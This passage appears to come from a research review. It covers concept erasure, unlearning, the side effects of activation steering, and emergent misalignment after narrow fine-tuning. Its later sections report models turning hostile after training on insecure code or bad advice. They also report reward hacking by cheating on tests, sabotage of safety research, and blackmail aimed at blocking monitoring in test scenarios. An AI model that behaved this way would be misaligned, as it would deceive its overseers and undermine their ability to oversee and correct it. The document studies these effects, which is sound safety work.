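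Results on newer generators are mixed. On SDXL, ESD scored 99 on erasure and 90.9 on neighbours for cat, 91 and 85.0 for castle, and 77 and 77.1 for dog. Both scores fell as κ rose from 0.65 for cat to 0.72 for castle and 0.92 for dog, but two of the three targets passed both thresholds. The failure of all 13 methods on average may therefore be partly specific to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The damage was much worse on FLUX, where ESD kept only 36 to 41 percent of the accuracy on neighbours but more than 95 percent on controls. The researchers couldn't test the role of κ there because their estimate was close to 1 even for an airplane and a teapot.

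### Removing only the part that isn't shared

The theorem's weak point, the assumption that neighbours must move along with the target, is what some newer methods try to exploit. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, describe a method called CARE. It builds on AdaVD, which subtracts the target's direction from the values that cross-attention passes to the image. CARE first records the values for a set of concepts to keep and collects them as the rows of a matrix B. It then replaces the target's direction t with

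d = (BᵀB/M + λI)⁻¹ t,

where M is the number of kept concepts, I is the identity matrix and λ sets how much protection they get. (The researchers write γ for λ.) The formula shrinks the parts of t that the kept concepts also use.

Suppose the only kept concept is (1, 0) and the target is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6. Subtracting the target's direction removes all of the target and a piece of length 0.6 from the kept concept. With λ = 0.5, CARE subtracts along a direction proportional to (0.4, 1.6), which removes 0.92 from the target and only 0.24 from the kept concept. As λ approaches zero, the kept concept's loss approaches zero, but the target's loss approaches only 0.8, which leaves the part that the two share. The later layers determine whether that remainder is enough to draw the target.

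In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, CARE erased the cartoon dog Snoopy slightly more thoroughly than AdaVD and changed other images less. For images of Mickey Mouse, the FID between versions from before and after the edit was 4.4 with CARE, 5.7 with AdaVD and 118 with MACE. When CARE erased Snoopy and Mickey together, though, it erased Mickey less thoroughly than AdaVD did. These scores don't measure indirect recovery, so they can't show that CARE is robust in the theorem's sense.

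Other methods apply the same idea to the model's weights. *HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows only weight changes that are nearly perpendicular to the concepts it aims to keep. It cut harmful images by 80 percent compared with the unedited model but lost some image quality, which the researchers call inevitable. *ICED* (2026) proves a theorem in the opposite direction to Wang and colleagues' bound. If the target's direction overlaps little with other concepts, subtracting it changes their scores only slightly. Low overlap therefore makes clean removal possible, at least in that simplified setting, but no one has proved that high overlap makes it impossible.

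*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) sets a firmer limit, but for the stricter goal of perfect erasure, where nobody can tell from the edited representation Z whether the original X contained the concept A. The information Z can keep about X is then at most H(X | A), the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. Suppose there are eight equally likely representations, four of horses and four of other animals. Identifying one takes 3 bits, and knowing whether it is a horse gives 1 of them, so perfect erasure can keep at most 2 bits. One way to keep both is to pair each horse with another animal and give the pair the same representation. If a horse is paired with a donkey, the model can no longer tell the two apart.

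An image generator doesn't have to meet this standard. If it drew an empty field whenever a prompt asked for a horse, the field would reveal what the prompt asked for, but the erasure would still count as successful.

### A controlled test in language models

Comparing horses with castles can't isolate the effect of overlap, because the two differ in many other ways. Earlier work on unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model) had a similar problem. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, 2024) trained image classifiers and selected sets of 3,000 training images to forget. They measured entanglement by dividing the spread within the "forget" and "retain" groups by the distance between the groups' averages. Every unlearning method they tested did worse when entanglement was high. But the highly entangled sets contained different images from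 the others, and some images may be harder to forget regardless of entanglement.

Wybitul and colleagues changed the model but kept the data and the unlearning methods the same. They trained the model with selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Data Filtering*. This method reserves a small part of the network for one subject. In this case, it reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden feed-forward units in each layer for biology.

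When the method trains on a biology article, the whole network makes predictions, but only the reserved part learns from the errors. On 10 percent of the other articles, the method switches off the reserved part so that the rest of the network learns to predict without it. The whole network trains on the remaining articles as usual.

Shilov and colleagues used this to make knowledge removable by setting the reserved weights to zero after training. This removed more biology knowledge than filtering biology out of the training data did, for the same loss of general knowledge. Restoring the original performance took 92 million tokens of further training on biology, compared with 13 million after RMU, a standard unlearning method. However, learning general knowledge took about 6 percent more computing power.

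Wybitul and colleagues left the reserved part in place and used the method only to control how separate biology was from everything else. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. One model had only standard training. The others switched to selective gradient masking for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the steps. More masking moved the representations of biology further from those of other subjects, according to three different measures.

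The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- Weighted gradient ascent makes the model worse at predicting biology text, especially the words it predicts most confidently, while continuing to train it on other subjects.
- Weight divergence regularisation trains only on the other subjects and rewards the model for moving its weights away from their original values.
- RMU pushes the activations for biology text towards random directions and holds the activations for other text close to their original values.

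They compared the models at the point where the average loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which typically means that a model gives the correct next token about two thirds of the probability it gave before. The most separated models' advantage over the model with standard training was about fourfold under weighted gradient ascent and RMU, but only 1.3-fold under weight divergence regularisation, where the error ranges overlapped. This may be because weight divergence regularisation never trains on biology text, so it has less opportunity to use the separation.

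Medicine, chemistry and earth science are closer to biology, and none of the unlearning methods was set up to protect them. Under weighted gradient ascent, the most separated models again lost only about a quarter as much performance in these subjects. The models ranked in the same order under weight divergence regularisation, but their error ranges overlapped. Under RMU there was no clear order.

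This is stronger causal evidence than the comparison of erasure methods. But selective gradient masking also concentrates biology knowledge in a small set of weights, so unlearning may do less damage because the knowledge is easier to locate, not because its representation is more separate. The models also started with different losses on biology. The researchers measured changes from each model's starting point, but a model that knows less biology may forget it differently.

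The six models also vary less than their number suggests, because they form two clusters with little difference in separation within each. The researchers repeated the unlearning with five random seeds but trained only one model at each level of masking, so chance differences between training runs could affect the results. The models are also tiny compared with those in current use.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) provides some support from larger models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Tang and Khanna added a training term that pushes the representations of text to forget away from those of text to keep. This improved the overall score of five unlearning methods in all 25 combinations of method and test. In the most relevant experiment, they first separated the representations without trying to make the model forget, then ran an unmodified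 unlearning method, which worked better than it did without the separation. The extra training could have had other effects, but the result agrees with the Wikipedia experiment, which separated the knowledge in a different way.

Entanglement can also affect how well a model forgets the target concept itself, and the direction of the effect depends on the unlearning method. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, scored questions about Harry Potter and US senators by how closely the people and things in each question are connected in the source texts. Before unlearning, models answered the highly connected questions correctly more often. One method, which trains a model to give generic continuations, weakened this correlation but left it positive, at 0.16 to 0.33. Another, which directly lowers the probability of the correct text, reversed it to between −0.14 and −0.25,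 so models then tended to answer the highly connected questions correctly less often.

Shah and colleagues also rewrote questions to mention more of the connected names. Correct answers rose from 11 to 69 percent under the first method and fell from 13 to 4 percent under the second. They take this as evidence that entanglement causes the difference. But adding names also gives the model more clues, and under the second method it adds more words that the model has learned to avoid. The experiment therefore shows that a question's wording affects accuracy after unlearning, but not that the structure of the model's knowledge is the reason.

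## What else moves when a language model's activations are steered?

Steering a language model towards one trait usually changes many others. In a study of 67 behaviours, steering one changed an average of 22 to 33 of the other 66, depending on the model. Because steering doesn't change the weights, researchers can switch it on and off and compare the results. They disagree about whether the similarity between two steering vectors predicts the side effects, but most of the evidence suggests that it does so only weakly.

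### Building and applying a steering vector

The usual steering vector for a trait is the average activation on examples that show the trait, minus the average on examples that don't. To use it, a program adds a multiple of the vector v to the activation h at one layer:

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. Ong and colleagues built each vector from about 50 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt called for the behaviour and the other suppressed it. They scaled the vector to length 1 and added it at every token of the prompt and the answer.

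A steering vector can pick up a second trait from the examples used to build it. Suppose an activation is two numbers, and later layers read politeness from the first and the length of the answer from the second. If polite examples average (5, 4) and blunt ones (2, 0), the difference is (3, 4), which becomes v = (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to unit norm. With α = 2, steering turns an activation of (1, 1) into (2.2, 2.6). Politeness rises by 1.2, but length also rises by 1.6 because the polite examples were longer. If both groups had the same average length, with averages of (5, 2) and (2, 2), v would be (1, 0) and only politeness would change.

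### Steering with a single feature

Another method avoids labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and then rebuilds the activation from them. In its simplest form,

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b) and ĥ = W_dec f + c,

where f lists the strengths of the features, ĥ is the rebuilt activation, and b and c are learned constants. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. To steer with a feature, a program raises or lowers its strength, which adds a multiple of that direction to the activation. Researchers name features after the texts that activate them, so a name describes what a feature detects, not what it does when someone turns it up.

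Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early test of this difference. The company steered its model Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 of the millions of features it had found, and measured social bias, political opinions and general knowledge. Moving a feature for awareness of gender bias from a strength of −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10 percent and the age bias score by 13 percent. A feature for opposition to abortion made the model choose anti-immigration answers 21.6 percent more often, compared with 3.9 percent for the feature about immigration itself.

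Opinions on abortion and immigration often go together in political writing, so the link between them may be an ordinary association. In a brief test, Anthropic found that prompting the model had side effects comparable to those of feature steering. Steering strengths beyond 5 in either direction sharply lowered general knowledge scores for all 29 features.

Later work found side effects further from the target behaviour, which testing that behaviour alone would miss. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that amplifying features for refusing requests lowered performance on several benchmarks. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, steering against social stereotypes worked as intended in models without fine-tuning, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs.

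### Measuring the side effects of 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues therefore measured all 67 behaviours on their list each time they steered one. The list covers areas such as coding, tutoring, emotional support and creative writing. The group studied three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Some vectors didn't reliably change the behaviour they were meant to change, so the group steered only 52, 52 and 47 behaviours in the three models, respectively.

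Steering can change a behaviour only in situations where that behaviour could appear. For instance, a model can't show that it asks for clarification unless a request is vague. The researchers therefore wrote six sets of prompts for different situations, including vague requests such as "Book me a flight.", and used 16 prompts from each. For every prompt, they generated four answers at each of five steering strengths, all within the range where the text remained coherent. Another language model then scored each answer on every behaviour, usually from 1 to 4.

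For each prompt, the group fitted a straight line to the scores as the steering strength increased. The average slope over the 96 prompts measures how much steering one behaviour changes another. This required about 128,000 answers per model.

Between 33 and 50 percent of the tested pairs showed a significant effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points in a smaller control test. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards clear explanations of policies made it take more initiative, and this 1.09-point effect was the largest for that model. Steering towards harmless traits can also weaken a model's safety behaviour.

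One pattern accounts for about 64 percent of the variation in these effects. It runs from minimal answers to elaborate ones, in which the model takes more initiative and gives more examples and background. This explains some unexpected links between concepts. For example, steering towards more secure code raised initiative by 0.92 points, probably because both involve adding things the user didn't ask for. Answer length alone explains at most 19 percent of the variation. About half of the significant effects mostly remained after the researchers removed the pattern.

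All the scores depend on the model that judged the answers. A second model, from another company, ranked answers much as the first did, with a correlation of 0.93 on the answers it rescored. Agreement with a human rater was weaker. When one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the correlation reached the group's target of 0.70 for only four behaviours.

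### Forecasting them from unsteered text

The group also tried to predict side effects without steering the model at all. Their forecast uses the activations and scores from 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers per model. From these they learn two things:

- a direction r_j for each behaviour j, at a later layer, that predicts the judge's score from the activation
- a matrix W that predicts the activation at the later layer from the activation at the steering layer.

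If steering adds v_i at the earlier layer, the predicted shift at the later layer is Wv_i. The forecast effect on behaviour j is then

⟨Wv_i, r_j⟩,

which is positive if steering should strengthen the behaviour and negative if it should weaken it.

The table shows how well several methods ranked the effects of steering a behaviour whose side effects they had not seen. A score of 1 would be a perfect ranking. The test includes only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the directions r_j reliably detected in ordinary text.

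| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine, corrected for what most vectors share | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Forecast without the matrix W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Full forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Forecast using the real shift after steering | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Copying the most similar behaviour already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
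| Estimated limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The full forecast beats cosine similarity but remains far below the limit. Replacing the predicted shift with the real one hardly helps, so most of the error must come from the directions r_j. These directions come from ordinary text, and steered activations may look different.

Among the tenth of effects it ranked as largest, the forecast correctly predicted whether the behaviour would strengthen or weaken 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common answer. But in the appendix, plain cosine similarity was right for 66 to 75 percent of its own top tenth, and the difference from the full forecast was not statistically significant. The forecast's clearer advantages are that it ranks effects better overall and can cover behaviours that have no working steering vector.

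How much a behaviour changes depends mostly on the behaviour itself, rather than on which behaviour researchers steer. Each behaviour's average sensitivity identified the largest effects better than the forecast did, but measuring it requires steering the model first.

### Why A can move B without B moving A

Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18 to 26 percent had effects with opposite signs, as with thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty in Gemma-3-4B. Cosine similarity can't represent this because it is symmetric. The forecast can because it uses both the vector that produces a behaviour (v) and the direction that detects it (r).

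Suppose a model's activations are (x, y), steering towards thoroughness adds (1, 0), and steering towards disclosing uncertainty adds (0, 1). These vectors are perpendicular, but steering with one can still change the other behaviour. If later layers calculate thoroughness as x − 0.5y and uncertainty disclosure as 0.5x + y, steering towards thoroughness also raises uncertainty disclosure by 0.5, while steering towards uncertainty disclosure lowers thoroughness by 0.5. If later layers instead calculate thoroughness from x alone, steering towards uncertainty disclosure leaves thoroughness unchanged, but steering towards thoroughness still raises uncertainty disclosure.

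In the real case, the signs may differ because a thorough answer has room to mention what is uncertain, while an answer that admits uncertainty may stop there. Ong and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but when they repeated the comparison on separate halves of the prompts, nearly all the opposite-signed pairs kept their signs.

### Features that look separate

Real text mixes concepts in unknown proportions, which makes it hard to say whether a method has separated them. Mueller and colleagues avoided this by generating about 382,000 sentences from a grammar, with known labels for four concepts:

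- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- subject area (news, science, fantasy or other).

The sentence "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", for example, is in the active voice and present tense, has a positive tone and is about science. To link two concepts, the researchers included more sentences that combined them, such as positive sentences about science, until the correlation between the concepts reached a chosen value between 0 and 1. They then trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations these sentences produced in two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

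The concepts looked well separated on the usual tests. Most features helped predict only one concept, though each concept was typically spread over about ten features. The group then took the feature most strongly correlated with each concept, set it to five times its highest normal value, and measured how strongly the final layer represented every concept.

The selectivity score divides the change in the target concept by the total change in all the other concepts. Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and autoencoder. At 0.25, the other changes add up to four times the intended one. That total covers seven to nine values, such as "past" and "negative", so each moved about half as much as the target on average. A few features were much more selective than the rest.

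Raising the correlation in the autoencoders' training sentences from 0.1 to 0.9 did not consistently make selectivity worse, so correlated training examples don't seem to be the main cause of poor selectivity. Interaction between features isn't the cause either, because steering two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of at least 0.98). The more likely explanation is that a feature can detect one concept but affect several when steered. For example, a feature may become active only for scientific sentences, while later layers also use its direction to determine sentiment and tense.

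### The dispute over similarity

The case for checking similarity is that a push along one direction spills over into overlapping ones. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, extend this to all the features that steering might disturb. If steering moves an activation from h to x, and f is the direction of another feature, they define the damage as the average of

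(f · (x − h))²

over those features. Suppose three other features point along (1, 0) and one along (0, 1). A step of 1 along the first axis does 0.75 units of damage and an equal step along the second does 0.25, so the same amount of steering can be three times as harmful in a crowded direction. Nobody can list all of a model's features, so the researchers estimate the crowding from its activations on ordinary text.

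In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the correlation between this measure and accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on six benchmarks. This is good evidence that geometry tracks overall damage, though some of the correlation may reflect steering strength, because a harder push moves the activation further and also lowers accuracy. The measure also gives only a total, so it doesn't predict which trait will change. Ong and colleagues also found that similarity between vectors was a poor guide to the effects between particular pairs, but a total based on similarity ranked behaviours by their overall side effects with correlations of 0.51, 0.84 and 0.34 in the three models.

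Two other studies concern how well steering works on its target, not its side effects. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.4 between how crowded a feature's surroundings are and how easily the feature steers. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, studied 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from pirate speech to sycophancy, and tested whether a larger separation between the positive and negative examples led to stronger steering. The correlation was −0.045, but with 50 behaviours the true correlation could still be up to about 0.24. The paper also describes separation as a difference in activations in one place and a difference in trait scores in another, so it is unclear how relevant the result is to geometry.

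If overlap causes the side effects, making the vectors perpendicular should prevent them. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, found that unmodified vectors interfered with one another, so they made them perpendicular to control several personality traits at once.

*Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) tested it directly with the "Big Five" personality traits. The researchers made the five trait vectors perpendicular to one another while keeping each close to its original direction. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' interview answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the size of the difference in scores between steering up and steering down in Llama-3-8B.

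| Steered trait | Intended change, original | Intended change, perpendicular | Largest side effect, original | Largest side effect, perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

On average, the largest side effect fell only from 3.1 to 2.9, about the same size as the intended change. In a second model, Ministral-8B, it fell from 2.6 to 2.2. However, the steering was very strong, since the largest possible difference on this scale is 4, and perpendicular vectors might help more at lower strengths. The judge may also link the traits itself, for example by rating any friendly answer as less neurotic.

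Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, avoided this problem by linking unrelated traits. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about invented characters with two traits each, such as one that loves owls and acacia trees. Afterwards the model still expressed neither preference when asked, but steering it towards owls made it name the acacia as its favourite tree in up to 60 percent of answers. Another character studied quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. When the model was steered towards an interest in quantum mechanics, it expressed a wish to conquer humanity in up to 90 percent of answers. The same steering didn't have these effects on a model that hadn't been trained on the documents.

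The researchers then removed from each vector the part that pointed towards the second trait. The second trait still appeared in up to 70, 80 and 60 percent of answers for the three characters they tested. These are the best results from many combinations of layer and strength, so they don't show how often this usually happens. Even so, this is the clearest evidence that steering can have a side effect when the vectors don't overlap. The model may have learned that the two traits belong to the same character, or persona, and filled in the second when steering supplied the first. Simply instructing the model to show the first trait also brought out the second in 45 to 56 percent of answers.

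### What later layers do to a perpendicular push

Two steering vectors that are perpendicular at one layer may not stay perpendicular at the next. If the next layer adds half of each vector's first number to its second, (1, 0) becomes (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) stays the same, so the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.45. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports the opposite change in a real model. Vectors trained at different layers worked about equally well, but by the time the effect of an early vector reached a later layer, it was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there. According to *ORBIT*, steering at a different layer changes the pattern of interference but doesn't avoid it.

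Nonlinear steps make the effect depend on the prompt as well. Most language models rescale activations before each major step, roughly by dividing them by their length. For example, an activation of (0, 4) becomes (0, 1). If steering first adds 3 to the first number, the activation is (3, 4), which has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). The second rescaled number falls from 1 to 0.8, although steering added nothing to it.

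Many models also contain gated layers, which multiply two quantities calculated from the activation. If the output is g × u and steering changes both, the output changes by

uΔg + gΔu + ΔgΔu.

The first two terms depend on the values of g and u before steering, so the same vector can have a large effect on one prompt and none on another. The last term grows with the square of the steering strength. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives the counterparts of the first two terms for the gated layers of language models but omits the squared terms, so its result is accurate only when the shift is small.

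At moderate strengths, most side effects probably come from how later layers mix directions rather than from the squared terms. Ong and colleagues found that straight lines fit most of their effects well, and the effects in Mueller and colleagues' experiment added up almost perfectly. Bas and Novak found a different pattern with very strong steering. As α increased, most traits became stronger and then faded, while the answers became less coherent and less relevant to the question. Across all their trials, steered answers scored 44 out of 100 for relevance, compared with about 80 when the researchers described the trait in the prompt.

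## How far does training on a narrow task spread?

Training a language model on a narrow task can change its answers on topics that the training data never mentions. After GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, 20 percent of its answers to eight unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 6 percent of its answers to 48 questions chosen in advance. Researchers have found similar effects after training on bad advice, old bird names and cheating in programming tests. The size of the effect varies so much with the model, the data and the questions that no single rate describes it.

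### Six thousand examples of insecure code

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests that did not mention security, each answered with insecure code and no comment or explanation. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80 percent of new requests. The researchers also asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It sometimes praised Nazi ideology or gave illegal advice, and 20 percent of its answers counted as misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. This is called emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful or hostile behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow flawed data.

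The group also trained three kinds of control model, and none became misaligned in a similar way:

- models trained on secure code
- "jailbroken" models, trained to comply with harmful requests
- models trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that openly asked for it, for example for a computer security class.

The jailbroken models helped with harmful requests but rarely gave hostile answers to other questions. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused harmful requests, but they gave harmful answers to ordinary questions.

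The security-class control shows that insecure code alone is not enough to produce misalignment, because only the requests differ. In the peer review file, *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a referee asked whether sinister words in the code, such as "kill" or "exploit", caused the effect. The researchers replied that neither word occurs in the data, and that the security-class models had trained on the same code. They think the model picks up on the intent behind the answers. The referee found this unproven, since mentioning a class may just be a strong cue to behave normally.

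Models give more misaligned answers when questions resemble their training data. The insecure-code models did so more often when the researchers asked them to write their answers as Python strings. The researchers also trained GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences that another copy had written under instructions to be evil. The sequences often included sinister numbers such as 666 and 911. These models were most misaligned when a question began with a list of numbers and asked for a short comma-separated answer, as in the training data.

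The effect can occur in a model that hasn't been trained as an assistant. Betley and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a plain text predictor. It answered everything with code, so they placed each question inside a small web program. The version trained on insecure code gave far more misaligned answers than the one trained on secure code. The exact rate is uncertain because some answers, such as code that makes a web page display "join my cult", are both insecure code and misaligned. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Tice and others varied the original training text instead, and the effect appeared with all four versions, including the one that produced the least misalignment before fine-tuning.

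### How an answer counts as misaligned

GPT-4o judged each answer twice on a scale from 0 to 100, once for alignment with human values and once for coherence. Betley and colleagues computed each score by averaging all the numbers GPT-4o might have written, weighted by their probabilities. They dropped answers with a coherence score below 50 and counted the rest as misaligned if their alignment score was below 30.

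Small differences near a cut-off can therefore change the result. If the judge gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 20 and 0.4 to a score of 50, the average is 32 and the answer does not count as misaligned. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the average is 29 and it does. The coherence filter also affects the reported rate, because incoherent answers are left out of the calculation. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 300 of them incoherent, and 140 of the remaining 700 are misaligned. The reported rate is 20 percent, although only 14 percent of all the answers were both coherent and misaligned.

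The choice of questions matters even more. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original researchers selected the eight questions after seeing the results, because the answers were interesting. They had pre-registered the 48 other questions, fixing them before seeing any results, and the rate on these was 6 percent. The 6 percent rate is a better guide to questions not picked for their results, though the 48 questions were never meant to represent ordinary use. A referee noted that models other than GPT-4o scored about 3 percent or less on the 48 questions. The original researchers replied with results for GPT-4.1, which scored much higher than GPT-4o on the same questions and about 50 percent on the eight.

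Measured rates also depend on the judge. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gupta and others in which the same answers produced substantially different rates under other judges and cut-offs. Rates from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same questions, judge and cut-offs.

### Bad advice

Training on bad advice has similar effects to training on insecure code. Turner and others created datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations. According to Betley and colleagues, training on these produced misalignment rates of up to 40 percent, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. Miles Wang and others at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice on law, education, careers and car maintenance, and that subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment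 than obvious ones.

Chua and others trained two models on several kinds of data. The table shows the models' misalignment rates. Most of the rates come from the peer review file, and the rate for Qwen3-32B on insecure code comes from Schreiber and Goldstein.

| Training data | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 18% | 48% |
| Bad legal advice | 5% | 40% |
| Bad security advice | 14% | 51% |
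| Insecure code | 0% | 48% |

Schreiber and Goldstein give about 42 percent for Qwen3-32B on medical data, so the two figures probably come from different evaluations.

The effects of training on bad advice can spread more easily than those of training on insecure code, partly because advice is closer to the test questions. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, reckless medical advice made all 12 models they trained misaligned, while insecure code did so consistently in only two of 12. Their test questions are about harm and human safety, so a model that has learned to be careless with patients may do badly on them without any surprising link between concepts. The spread from insecure code to hostility is harder to explain this way.

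Most of these datasets came from language models, which might pass on hidden traits. To avoid this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on human-written answers to online chemistry questions, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets of answers caused broad misalignment, but the downvoted answers caused more. Because even good answers can make a chat model less safe, these experiments need a benign control. The damage also varied by question. In one case, harmlessness scores after training ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100.

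### Old bird names

Even training on harmless answers can change how a model responds on unrelated subjects. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and others trained GPT-4.1 to name a bird species when asked, using 208 outdated names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). Afterwards, the model answered questions on other subjects as if it were the 19th century. The effect was much weaker in open models.

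Clarke and colleagues found a way to strengthen this effect in two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it. In the training data, they put the name Michael before each request that was answered with an outdated bird name, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". They also added requests from James or Alice, which were answered with names from the same book that are still current, such as "Sharp-shinned Hawk". They then asked the models ten general questions, and another model judged whether each answer showed a 19th-century persona.

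Models trained on 600 outdated bird names alone showed the persona in at most 10 percent of answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with current names raised the rate to 71.9 percent in Qwen and 77.3 percent in Gemma, while the rate for other users stayed low. Longer training doesn't explain the increase. When the researchers trained Gemma on the same total number of examples but only 100 outdated names, the rate was 7.7 percent. They think the current names teach the model to connect the old-fashioned style with Michael instead of with questions about birds.

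The persona spread to new topics but remained tied to one name, so a test that never mentioned Michael would have missed it. A model trained on a mixture of good and bad data can likewise seem safe on ordinary questions but behave differently when a certain cue appears. This complicates the idea that good data dilutes bad data. In support of that idea, Miles Wang and others found that when they mixed secure and insecure code, at least 75 percent of the examples had to be insecure to cause emergent misalignment.

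### Learning to cheat on tests

The examples so far all involve training on answers that someone supplied. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This may lead to reward hacking, in which the model finds ways to score well without doing the task.

MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported in 2025 that learning to cheat on programming tasks can lead to broad misalignment. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety research.

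Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect, so that honest solutions would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by writing the expected answers directly into the code. Its instructions hinted at these tricks. As a control, the researchers trained other copies on a version of the tasks without the loopholes.

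They measured misalignment in three ways. An automated auditor held conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. One scenario gave the model a chance to use blackmail to block a new monitoring system, and another gave it a chance to frame a colleague for a financial violation. The model's overall score was the average of ten measures from these tests, with higher scores meaning more misaligned.

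Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, reaching scores between 0.25 and 0.36 by the end of those runs. There was no such rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, which is good evidence that cheating, and not reinforcement learning in general, caused the change. But the test scenarios give the model an obvious chance to misbehave, so the scores don't measure how often it would do so in ordinary use. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the misalignment from spreading.

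The effects of training on reward hacking don't always spread this far. When Miles Wang and others trained models on examples of cheating in real coding tasks, the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Clarke and colleagues found that the result can depend on what else is in the data. After they trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating with instructions to make the grading program pass, it gave misaligned answers to 6.7 percent of questions under those instructions. The rate was 15.7 percent when only 20 percent of the examples involved cheating and the rest were normal answers under normal instructions. Under the normal instructions, the rate stayed close to what it was before this training.

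### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI describes a case of accidental spread in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, often as metaphors in answers that had nothing to do with mythical creatures.

An optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language, produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. ChatGPT therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response with this personality as without it.

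The instructions explain only part of this. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style, and this reward unintentionally encouraged mentions of creatures too. When OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", the reward was higher for answers containing these words in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. For example, if mentions rose from 100 to 300 per 10,000 Nerdy answers and from 2 to 6 per 10,000 other answers, both rates would have tripled. The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality but remained far more common there.

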